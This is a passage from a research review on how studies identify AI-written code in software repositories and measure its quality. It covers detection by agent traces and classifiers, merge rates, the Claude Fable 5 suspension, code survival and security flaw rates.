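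The researchers matched 36,855 of the 42,792 smaller units and 7,471 of the 9,843 files to earlier human code, and dropped the rest. This comparison excludes any project built with AI from its first day, because it has no earlier human code. Such projects may include many where the developer left nearly everything to a model.

### Traces left by coding agents

Code written by coding agents is easier to identify because many agents leave traces in the repository. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues list these traces for dozens of tools in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Claude Code adds a co-author line to its commits by default. OpenAI's Codex uses branch names that begin with "codex/" for its pull requests, though it doesn't sign its commits. Some agents have their own GitHub accounts.

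These signs rarely produce false positives. For *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects for them and checked samples by hand. Of the 397 commits and 398 pull requests they checked, 8 commits and 1 pull request were clear false positives, and another 19 commits were borderline. Researchers can also test a method by running it on code from before agents were common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) did this with pull requests from early 2024 in AI research repositories and found no matches.

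Recall is a bigger problem. Robbes and colleagues also looked for files that configure agents, including files that developers had told Git not to store. Only 61% of the projects with such files had any commits marked as an agent's. Most of the others don't seem to have tried an agent and abandoned it, though some may have. Of the projects where the share of marked commits had fallen to zero, the researchers examined the 500 with the largest falls. Half had since added or changed an agent's configuration or instructions, which suggests that they were still using agents.

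Developers can switch off the co-author line, tell the agent not to add it, or commit the agent's code themselves. Some projects require developers to leave out this credit. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) used a language model to sort the rules in agent instruction files from popular repositories. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting an AI tool and 3.5% required it. For pull request descriptions, more files required disclosure (5.7%) than prohibited it (1.9%). A search of commits and a search of pull requests can therefore find different projects, even if all of them use agents equally.

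The signs also overrepresent some tools. Among projects with agent instructions and at least one marked commit in their latest 100 commits, 88% had a mark from Claude. Datasets of agents' pull requests, such as AIDev, omit code that developers commit directly. Claude Code's workflow didn't include pull requests until September 2025, so earlier pull requests provide little evidence about one of the most widely used agents.

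An agent's co-author line can be correct and still cover code that the developer wrote, for example when a project combines all the commits in a pull request into one. Even when commits are kept separate, the line doesn't show how much of the code came from the agent.

Session logs can show whether a person or an AI wrote each line. But voluntary collections such as SWE-chat miss people who work in private, and probably many who would be embarrassed by their prompts. Codex links to its own detailed logs from its pull requests, but the public can't open them.

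### Classifiers trained to recognise AI code

A classifier identifies AI-written code from the code itself, for instance by measuring how predictable each word or symbol is to a language model. It can therefore find AI-written code that nobody disclosed, but it makes many more errors than methods that rely on comments, signatures or volunteers.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, combined five detectors designed for ordinary text. They collected about 40,000 human-written files from 2008 to 2010, before today's coding tools existed, and had 11 language models write about 40,000 more. They used 30% of these files to choose and group the detectors and the other 70% for the final test, in which precision was 71.6% and recall was 72.2%.

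Half the files in the test were human-written, so these figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 28.6% of the human files. If that rate held in real projects, the classifier would flag more than a quarter of the files in a project with no AI-written code. In the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, it flagged 25.4% of Java files and 45.4% of TypeScript files.

Researchers can correct such figures if they know the error rates:

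true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

For TypeScript, this gives (45.4 − 28.6) ÷ (72.2 − 28.6), or about 39%. For Java, it gives a negative number, which is impossible, so the error rates in real Java projects must differ from those in the test.

Web and application development makes up 56% of the test's AI-written files but only 26% of its human ones, so a detector could score well partly by responding to the subject. The human files are also more than a decade older than most of the code in the study, and human code from 2022 may look more like a model's output than code from 2008 does. The study's estimate that AI contributed 60% to 68% throughout 2022 is hard to believe, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Wang and colleagues chose not to analyze the classifier's errors in depth and left the effect of those errors on the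 other findings to future work.

In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran existing detectors on eight active repositories. The share of code the detectors flagged fell between 2021 and 2025, even though developers were adopting AI tools very quickly. The researchers had no correctly labelled code from those projects to set the detectors' threshold, so they used one from earlier work, and they describe their results as a proxy. It seems more likely that the detectors miss code from newer models than that these eight projects used less AI over time. Detectors can also miss AI-written code that a developer has heavily edited.

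### What random labelling errors do

Even a much better classifier can flag a mix of AI-written and human-written files when AI-written code is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 files are AI-written, and a classifier detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the human-written files. Suppose also that 20% of the AI-written files and 10% of the human-written files have flaws.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Share AI-written | Flawed |
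|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI | 900 | 450 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% | 10.1% |

Only two-thirds of the flagged files are AI-written, although the classifier is right about 94.5% of all files. The true difference of 10 percentage points in flaw rates shrinks to about 6.6, because each group now contains some of the other's code. In general,

measured difference = true difference × (AI share of labelled group − AI share of comparison group)

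Random labelling errors shrink the measured difference between AI-written and human-written code, but they can't create or reverse one as long as the group labelled AI-written contains a larger share of AI-written code than the comparison group. Errors are random in this sense if, among files of the same origin, flawed code is no more likely to be mislabelled than sound code.

Random labelling errors of this size couldn't explain why Mao and colleagues measured mostly small differences between AI-written and human code. If 87% of the labelled functions are AI-written and none of the comparison functions are, a true 10-point difference would appear as 8.7 points, or 7.9 points at the lower end of the confidence interval for precision. For it to appear as only 1 point, about 77% of the comparison code would also have to be AI-written, which is very unlikely for code from before a project's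 first known use of AI.

The correction for random labelling errors is also small for security alerts. Code labelled as AI-written had 3.5 fewer alerts per thousand lines than human code. With 87% precision, the true gap would be about 4.0, making AI-written code look slightly better.

Labelling errors can be systematic. If a classifier mistakes neat, sound human code for a model's work, those files will lower the flaw rate of the AI group. This can make AI-written code look safer than human code when it isn't.

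### Selective disclosure

A sample can also mislead even when every label in it is correct. Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions and 200 of them (20%) are flawed, compared with 15% of human-written functions. If developers credit the model for 20% of the sound functions and 10% of the flawed ones, a researcher will find 160 sound functions and 20 flawed ones. The measured flaw rate is 11.1%, so the model looks safer than people. If developers instead credit it for 10% of the sound functions and 20% of the flawed ones, the measured rate is 33.3%.

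This error can occur even with perfect precision, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. The calculation is the same as for acceptance, except that disclosure happens later.

Developers may routinely credit an AI tool after testing its code, or they may add "ChatGPT wrote this" to warn that nobody has checked it. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests, which gives contributors a reason to hide AI use.

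Project policies can also add or remove signs of AI use. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), 48.8% of open-source AI policies require disclosure. The JavaScript project Deno rejects pull requests if it suspects undisclosed AI use, while the Python library Requests tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags. Only one policy in the study named code comments as the place to disclose, so a contributor could follow nearly all of these policies without leaving anything that a search like Mao and colleagues' would find.

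Some evidence suggests that contributors often don't disclose AI use in poor work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", a term for low-quality AI-generated contributions. Contributors had disclosed AI use in only about 14% of them. But there is no matching figure for good AI-written pull requests, so the study can't show that contributors disclose AI use less often when the work is bad. Maintainers sometimes relied on intuition, so some of the pull requests may not have been AI-written. Two of the 76 repositories supplied 42% of the sample.

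A few people can account for most of the code with disclosed AI use. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) describes a project in which half of the commits in 2026 disclosed AI use. One maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits, so a study that pooled the commits would mostly measure how that person works.

Selective disclosure is a more serious concern for Mao and colleagues' results than random labelling error. The typical AI-written function in a repository could be worse than the labelled ones if developers mainly credit models for code they have reviewed carefully, or better if they mainly use comments as warnings. The manual checks can't distinguish these possibilities, because they cover only files that contain a comment.

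To test whether the AI-written code that developers credit publicly differs from the AI-written code they don't, researchers could ask developers in a few projects to log all their AI use privately, then compare the two groups. The logs would also need to cover developers who don't normally volunteer for such studies.

### AI-written code in the human group

Many studies treat code with no mark of AI use as human-written. The resulting error is small while AI use is rare but grows as AI use spreads. The last column shows how large a true 10-point difference in flaw rates would appear if researchers relied on signatures that identify 30% of AI-written code and never flag human-written code.

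| AI-written share of all code | AI-written share of unmarked code | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2% | 9.3 points |
| 50% | 41.2% | 5.9 points |
| 80% | 73.7% | 2.6 points |

By the last row, most of the supposedly human code is AI-written. The signatures are as precise as before, so checking marked commits by hand wouldn't reveal the problem. A researcher who repeated the study each year might conclude that models were improving relative to human programmers, when the share of AI-written code in the comparison group was growing.

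Classifiers have a similar problem. If a classifier catches 90% of AI-written files and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, the share of flagged files that are AI-written rises from 67% when a tenth of all files are AI-written to 99% when nine-tenths are. But in the second case, almost half of the unflagged files are AI-written too, so a 10-point difference between AI-written and human-written code shrinks to about 5 points when researchers compare flagged with unflagged files.

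Using older code for comparison reduces much of the risk of mistaking AI-written code for human-written code, but developers may have used AI before the first known use. Copilot became available in 2021, and its completions leave no trace. If the first comment crediting an AI tool dates from 2024, some of the code from the previous three years may also have come from a model.

Older code is more certainly human-written, but less comparable with recent AI-written code. A file from 2020 may use older libraries and follow conventions that the project has since abandoned, and a static analyser could count those as differences between people and models. Kraishan avoided this problem by comparing agents' pull requests with human ones from the same seven months, but some developers in the human group may have used an AI assistant without saying so.

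## What merging and later changes show

Once researchers have identified the pull requests that came from an agent, the easiest outcome to measure is whether someone merged them. A merge shows only that an account with permission to merge added the change to the project. That account may belong to a maintainer who read the code carefully or to the developer who launched the agent minutes earlier. Later edits, fixes and reverts can reveal problems that nobody noticed at the time of the merge, but they take months to accumulate and are harder to interpret.

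### Acceptance rates by agent

Many studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a public dataset that labels each pull request with the agent that wrote it. It contains 930,292 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026). Researchers often use only the 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), as Kraishan did. These date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents that wrote them are now well over a year old.

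*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports the acceptance rate, the share of submitted pull requests that were merged, for each agent and type of task. The last column is the average across ten task types (nine for Claude Code), weighted equally.

| Agent | Pull requests | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | Average of task types |
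|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 92% | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 74% | 60% | 68% | 67% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 75% | 57% | 57% | 66% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 71% | 54% | 43% | 55% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 61% | 38% | 42% | 45% |

Codex wrote 65% of these pull requests, so the overall acceptance rate of 71% largely reflects its results. Without Codex, the rate is about 51%. Every agent's acceptance rate was also 11 to 23 percentage points higher for documentation than for new features. Codex had the highest rate in all three task types shown, so a larger share of easy tasks can't fully explain its advantage.

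Agents' acceptance rates might differ partly because they open pull requests at different stages. Suppose two agents each write 100 changes, and 60 of each agent's changes are good. The first agent opens a pull request for every change, and maintainers merge the 60 good ones, so its acceptance rate is 60%. The second shows each change to the developer first. The developer discards 30 of the bad ones and opens pull requests for the other 70. Maintainers again merge the 60 good ones, so the second agent's acceptance rate is 86%, although its code is no better.

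AIDev records which account opened a pull request, but not whether a developer read the code first. According to Russo, Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the developer's account. The last three also have the highest acceptance rates, as we would expect if developers discarded bad changes before submitting the rest. But with only five agents, the pattern could easily have another cause.

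Other figures suggest that developers often judge the code before the pull request opens, or don't judge it at all. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests. Across all five agents, Russo found that 57.7% of merges came within six minutes of the pull request opening.

### Whether merged changes do what they claim

Researchers can test merged code against its description if the description makes a measurable claim, such as that the change makes a program faster. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, identified 1,262 performance fixes by agents in a newer version of AIDev and ran some of them. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 delivered less than promised, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program handled inputs that the tests didn't cover.

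The claims held for only 6 of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers could run. Maintainers may therefore have filtered out some bad fixes. The comparison with merged fixes is weak, though, because every merged fix in the sample had changed a test, while every rejected one came with a reported measurement. The researchers also ran each rejected fix only three times, mostly on workloads that an agent had built.

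Acceptance was more closely related to a repository's past dealings with agents than to the content of the fix. It rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the repository, and from 33% to 84% with the repository's merge rate for other agent pull requests. Qi and colleagues found no higher acceptance for fixes that included tests. This pattern could arise because maintainers learned from experience that an agent is reliable in their project, or because they stopped checking its work carefully.

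### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

If developers are more willing to accept code from better models, merge rates should rise when they switch to one. Comparing the users of two models is a poor test of this, because keen or experienced developers may adopt the newer model first and give it their hardest tasks. An unusual event in June 2026 allowed a better test.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, a US export-control directive forced the company to withdraw it, and access returned on July 1. During the 19-day suspension, most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua (2026) treated the suspension as a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. A natural experiment is an event outside the participants' control that changes one condition and leaves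 much else the same.

Hua identified 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 around the same time but never used Fable 5. Hua could tell which model a developer had used because Claude Code can add a line naming the model to a pull request's description. The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

The analysis is a difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the merge rate of the Fable 5 users fell from 93% to 90% when they lost the model, while the other developers' rate fell from 92% to 91%, perhaps because of a holiday. Subtracting the other developers' 1-point fall from the Fable 5 users' 3-point fall gives an estimated 2-point fall from losing the model. Hua's statistical model also adjusts for lasting differences between developers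 and for each calendar day, and it averages the periods before and after the suspension, when Fable 5 was available.

The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than without it (95% confidence interval: −1.4 to +4.3). The data are therefore compatible with no effect, a small decrease, or an increase of up to about 4 points.

This design assumes that without the suspension, both groups' merge rates would have changed in the same way. As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5 came out. Nobody had the model in either period, so the estimate should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which isn't statistically significant but is larger than the main estimate. An effect of one or two points would therefore be hard to tell from ordinary fluctuation.

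Developers also didn't use Fable 5 for everything. It wrote 82% of their pull requests in the first three days, under 1% during the suspension, and 27% after access returned. After adjusting for this partial use, the estimated gain is 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with a wider interval (−2.6 to +8.0).

### Five model upgrades

Hua also followed 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five releases in 2026 and compared their pull requests in the week before the release with those in the week after.

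| Upgrade | Developers | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro | Change in merge rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 115 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 113 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 404 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 458 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 118 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

Across the five upgrades combined, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Merge rates also fell slightly in the same weeks among developers who kept using another model, so part of the decline probably had nothing to do with the upgrades, and it does not show that newer models made things worse.

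These developers chose to switch, so the upgrades are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the suspension, but they give a more precise estimate. Even at the top of the combined interval, an average upgrade raised the merge rate by only 0.2 points.

### Why better models might not raise the merge rate

The merge rate could not have risen much. In the week before an upgrade, the developers who switched already had about 94% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and 84% of them had every one merged. A perfect model could have added only about 6 points. Outcomes with more room to improve didn't improve either. About three quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share stayed the same with access to Fable 5, though the interval runs from −5.8 to +5.8 points. Among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request before an upgrade, those who switched did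 no better afterwards than those who didn't.

A more serious problem is that the author usually decided whether to merge. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, the author merged 95%, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Even authors with no visible role in the repository merged nearly all of their own work, probably because GitHub doesn't publish every permission. METR's maintainers, by contrast, judged code they hadn't requested and turned down many patches that passed the tests. A developer who merges almost everything will have a high merge rate with either model, even if one writes much better code.

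Automated checks, such as tests and builds, don't depend on how lenient the author is. About 19% of the pull requests that ran them had at least one failure, so there was much room for improvement. After the upgrades, that share changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). Lenient authors are therefore less likely to explain the whole null result, but a project's checks can miss the same faults as a benchmark's hidden tests.

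Developers may also attempt harder work with a better model. If someone who used to delegate only small repairs starts delegating whole features, the merge rate could stay the same even though the model has improved a lot. Hua looked for signs of this and found no clear change in the length of descriptions, the number of files they mentioned, or the share of pull requests that added features. These are crude measures of difficulty, since the description of a subtle bug can be as short as that of a trivial one.

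Hua suspects that the older models could already do most of what developers were asking for, so problems like the extra ones a newer model solves on SWE-Bench Pro rarely came up. That would explain why developers were already merging nearly everything before the upgrades. But the merge rate would also be high if developers accepted mediocre code, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

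The study is good evidence against a large rise in merge rates among developers like these. They may be unusual, because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in the description. The study also doesn't show that the models write equally good code or save equal amounts of time. A developer might reach a mergeable result after one prompt with Fable 5 and five with Opus 4.8, and each result would count as one merge. The number of merged pull requests per week would capture some of the time saved. It rose by 2.4% after the upgrades relative to developers who didn't switch (interval −4.9% to +10.2%), so the study can't exclude a 10% rise in output, which a company might care about a great deal.

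### Differences between repositories

On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5, even though Opus 4.8 had the lower benchmark score. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the original gap seems to have come from differences in who used each model and in which repositories.

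Russo studied a different outcome, the time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it, and used the intraclass correlation to measure what share of the variation in that time lies between repositories.

Russo illustrates this with two repositories. In repository A, three pull requests wait 1, 2 and 4 hours. In repository B, three wait 20, 40 and 80 hours. Within each repository, the longest wait is four times the shortest, but a typical wait in B is 20 times as long as in A. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal distances, about 88% of the variation among these six waits lies between the repositories, so a pull request's wait can be predicted fairly well from its repository alone.

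Suppose the typical waits stay at 2 and 40 hours, but waits within each repository vary by a factor of 50. In A, they might be 17 minutes, 2 hours and 14 hours. The typical waits differ by as much as before, but the share of total variation due to differences between the repositories falls to about 47%, because waits within each repository vary more.

For 25,841 real agent pull requests in 392 repositories, the share was 39% after adjusting for the size and type of the change, the agent, and repository features such as popularity, language and age. Excluding one influential repository lowered the share to 31%.

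The repository also mattered more for agents than for humans. Among 280 repositories that received both kinds of pull request, the share was 30% for agents and 17% for humans. In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait was about 2.8 times as long for agents and 2.2 times as long for humans. Rejection also varied more between repositories for agents. Some of the difference may exist before review, because the size of agents' pull requests also varies more between repositories.

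Only 107 of the 392 repositories received pull requests from more than one agent. Data from the other repositories can't show whether Codex's high acceptance rate is due to Codex or to the projects that use it. If one project merges nearly everything and uses only Codex, while another rejects most contributions and uses only Copilot, Codex will look better even if the two agents write identical code.

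### Conflicting findings on survival

Since a merge can happen within minutes and without a reviewer, researchers also measure how long the code stays unmodified, which they call survival. This seems a tougher test, because developers have time to use the code and find its faults. But researchers disagree about whether agents' code survives longer than human code.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (a different team from the one that calculated the acceptance rates) summarise published findings on how agents' code changes after it is committed. Popescu and colleagues checked commits after three days, one week and three weeks, and found that human commits were more likely to have all their lines intact than commits from any agent they studied. Xia and Miller followed lines in 182 repositories over a year and found that agents' lines changed at about the same rate as human lines, but that the changes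 to agents' lines were more often bug fixes.

Kraishan counted follow-up commits to each pull request's most-changed file. Pull requests from Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor had fewer than those from humans, and pull requests from Codex and Devin had about as many. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked only for confirmed bug fixes within 30 days and found that the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans'.

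These studies could disagree because they cover different code or measure it differently. To find out how much the method matters, Rahman and colleagues kept the code fixed and varied the analysis. They reused the 854,139 lines from their earlier study, which agents and people had added to 215 repositories. They compared humans with two groups of agents: Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees, and Devin alone, to which developers delegate whole tasks.

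The main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly developers modify agent-written and human-written code. Suppose that on a given day they modify 10 of every 1,000 human-written lines that have survived so far. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that they modify 8 of every 1,000 surviving agent-written lines that day, and a ratio of 1.5 means that they modify 15. A ratio below 1 means that agents' code lasts longer. The method counts lines still unmodified at the end of the study as having survived at least that long, without assuming that they will never change.

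The measured rate of modification depends on how researchers track lines and which files they include. Some earlier methods track a line by its position in the file, so inserting a new line above it can look like a change. In a manual check of 299 lines, only 36% of the modifications reported by such a method were real, compared with 99% for a method that tracks the line itself. Files that software generates also affect the rate, because regenerating one replaces all its lines at once. Excluding these files lowered the share of human lines changed during the study from 46.5% to 25.0%. With the same exclusion, the share was 21.5% for Devin's lines and 20.1% for the supervised agents' lines.

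A single pull request can also reverse the direction of a result. One pull request from Devin added 36,537 lines, 42% of all Devin's code in the study after generated files were removed, and developers later modified only 4.8% of those lines. Excluding it changed Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90, which suggests its code lasted slightly longer than human code, to 1.42, which suggests the opposite. Neither ratio was statistically significant.

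### Why the margin of error matters

The method of calculating uncertainty had the largest effect on the verdict for Devin. A standard calculation treats every line as an independent observation. But if a developer runs a formatting tool that changes 5,000 lines in one commit, those changes reflect one decision, and counting them separately makes the result look far more certain than it is.

Clustering by repository corrects for this by allowing lines in the same repository to change together. The margin of error then depends mainly on how many repositories there are and how much they differ, and adding more lines from the same project does little to reduce it. For Devin's hazard ratio of 0.90, the 95% interval runs from 0.88 to 0.91 if every line is independent, and from 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering. The clustered interval is compatible with Devin's code changing at anywhere from less than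 half to nearly twice the rate of human code, so it doesn't show that Devin's code lasts longer, as the narrower interval seems to.

Rahman and colleagues tried 88 combinations of methods (specifications), 22 for each row of this table. Each cell gives the number of specifications in which agents' code lasted longer than human code, the difference was not significant, or developers modified agents' code sooner.

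| Agents | Repositories compared | Every line independent (longer / no difference / sooner) | Clustered by repository (longer / no difference / sooner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | All together | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised agents | Within the same one | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin | All together | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin | Within the same one | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

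When all repositories were analysed together and every line was treated as independent, 15 of the 22 specifications showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner. With clustering, only 3 did. To check whether those 3 could be chance, the researchers shuffled the pull requests' authorship labels 500 times and repeated the analysis. About a third of the shuffles produced at least as many such results. The last row shows that treating lines as independent can mislead, because it gives 11 significant results in one direction and 7 in the other for the same agent's code.

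The comparison within repositories doesn't establish that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 repositories contained both, so it could reliably detect a difference only if one kind of code changed about three times as fast as the other.

The result for supervised agents is more consistent. Of their 44 hazard ratios, 42 were below 1, and shuffling the labels rarely produced as many significant results. Much of this result comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any given time than human lines in the same repositories (hazard ratio 0.65, interval 0.46 to 0.95). For Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the intervals were too wide to show whether their lines were more or less likely to change than human lines.

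The researchers also applied approximate versions of the five published designs to their own data. Each headline result depended on at least one choice of method. For example, the direction of Xia and Miller's finding that agents' code needs more bug fixes depended on whether a language model (hazard ratio 1.37) or keyword rules (0.68) classified the commits, though neither result was significant. Some of the published disagreement may come from the methods rather than the code.

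### Changes over 90 days

Mao and colleagues studied a different kind of AI-written code, mostly code that developers had credited to ChatGPT in a comment. They compared each commit with a human one from the same repository after 7, 30 and 90 days. The two differed little in the first week. After 30 and 90 days, the AI-assisted code had been edited more often and by more people, and a later commit was slightly more likely to fix something. Its last edit within the 90 days also came later. The averages were low, so a small share of the commits probably needed most of the extra work.

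A study that stopped after a week would have missed this difference. But the human code was older and came from a stable period in each project. If a project was growing faster by the time its developers started using AI, they may have edited all its code more often, whoever wrote it.

The researchers identified fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" and "revert", which is also imprecise. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, a developer reformatted 128 lines that Devin had written so that they would pass the project's automated checks, and the commit message began with "fix". A keyword search would count this commit as a repair, although most of the changes didn't alter the structure of the code.

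Mao and colleagues also measured how long it took before a different developer modified the code. The average was 28 days for AI-assisted commits and 11 days for human ones. The original developer may have maintained the AI-assisted code for longer, or other developers may have had less reason to change it. They may also have avoided it because they didn't understand it.

### Good code and neglected code

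Survival figures are ambiguous in the same way. A line may stay unmodified for a year because it works, because nobody uses the feature, or because the project has been abandoned. It may also contain a flaw that nobody has found, such as the SQL injection vulnerability in the unsubscribe function. If developers find flaws more slowly in AI-written code because nobody wrote it by hand and few people have read it closely, that code could stay unmodified longer than human-written code and still be less secure.

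Early changes are just as ambiguous, because developers edit code to extend it as well as to repair it, and they are more likely to extend a feature that people use. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the commits that modified earlier lines fixed a defect. The share was nearly the same for supervised agents, Devin and humans. A higher rate of change therefore doesn't by itself mean more defects.

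Reverts are a clearer sign that something went wrong, but they are rare. In Hua's suspension study, developers reverted 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests (0.3%) within 30 days, and the rate was the same for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. With so few cases, even a large difference between the models could go undetected. Developers may also fix a fault in a new commit, which doesn't count as a revert.

Researchers could learn more from code survival if they also knew how often each function ran and why developers changed it. They could then compare AI-written and human functions that run equally often in the same project, and count only the changes that fixed defects. They would still miss defects nobody had found, so they would also need to test the surviving code directly.

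## Security flaws and code structure in the two kinds of study

Researchers can scan or attack code directly to find flaws without waiting for developers to discover them. They have tested test answers, chat transcripts, files on GitHub and live websites, and the share they found flawed ranges from about 2% to 91%. This range reflects both real differences in the code and differences in what the researchers counted.

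### Tests with artificial prompts

Pearce and colleagues' figure of about 40% describes Copilot in 2021, so it is now mainly of historical interest. They advised pairing Copilot with security tools during both training and code generation. Security companies have since run similar tests on current models.

Veracode, which sells tools that find flaws in software, tested 11 new models on 80 tasks for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*. The prompts don't mention security, and each task has both safe and unsafe solutions. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, a report on Veracode's tests, gives the example of a developer who asks for a database query. The model can keep the user's text separate from the command or write code that allows SQL injection. In the 2026 test, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 68%, while six of the 11 models had pass rates between 50% and 53%.

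Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, virtually unchanged from the year before. The 44% failure rate looks like a repeat of the 2021 result, but it depends on the choice of tasks. According to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, models passed 63% of the Python tasks and 30% of the Java tasks, so a test with only Java tasks would have had a 70% failure rate. The flat trend is more informative than the level, although weak new models could hold down the average while the best ones improve.

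Checkmarx, another security company, paid for a test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report ran the test. Checkmarx said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, which tests short pieces of code. Others came from SusVibes, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from past vulnerability fixes in open-source projects.

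The four models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task tested for. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* instead describes the 24% to 36% as the share of working code that was secure. On that reading, between 20% and 34% of all answers worked and were secure. The two readings give similar results here because nearly all the code worked, but they would differ greatly in a test where half the answers failed to run.

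Kabanov also tried adding steps. When the model first had to write a threat model, which lists likely attacks and defenses, the share of answers that were both secure and working rose to 43–49%. A security review after the coding raised it to 47–56%. With the two steps, each answer took four to five times as much computation. In several cases, the right defense appeared in a model's plan but not in its code.

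Such results make these companies' products look necessary. The same is true of Endor Labs, which reports in *Is AI Coding Safe?* that about 83% of the code today's best agents write on SusVibes is vulnerable. But researchers without a product to sell have found much the same. Zhao and colleagues report that 79.3% of the working solutions from the agent that solved the most tasks were insecure. All of these tests, academic and commercial, use tasks that make mistakes likely, so their results can't be taken as flaw rates for ordinary work.

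### Code from real conversations

*WildCode Revisited*, by Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, uses real prompts instead of artificial ones. The researchers searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, and found 82,843 conversations that contained code. The models, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. The code is raw output, and the data doesn't show whether anyone used it.

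Khanmohammadi and colleagues scanned the code with OpenGrep, a static analyser, using 648 rules, each matching an insecure pattern in a program's text. They used separate tools for regular expressions (patterns for searching text). The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts. The paper reports 3.93% for SQL and 0.47% for random numbers, which don't match its counts.

| Kind of code | Examined | Vulnerable | Share |
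|---|---|---|---|
| Hash functions, used for example to store passwords | 264 conversations | 54 | 20% |
| Database queries in SQL | 970 conversations | 61 | 6% |
| Random numbers | 3,032 conversations | 17 | 0.6% |
| Regular expressions | 1,203 expressions | 354 | 29% |

The regular expressions in the last row can take an extremely long time on carefully chosen input, which lets an attacker stall a program. This is a danger only if the program applies them to untrusted text, so 29% is probably too high. Java programs that rebuilt objects from stored data did worst. None of the 30 checked whether the data came from a trusted source.

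ChatGPT used outdated hash functions even when real users asked for code for their own purposes, so the flaws in laboratory tests are not just a product of contrived wording. The users also rarely brought up security, and only six follow-up messages in the 1,214 English conversations with flagged code asked about secure coding. This supports the decision by Veracode and others to leave security out of their main prompts.

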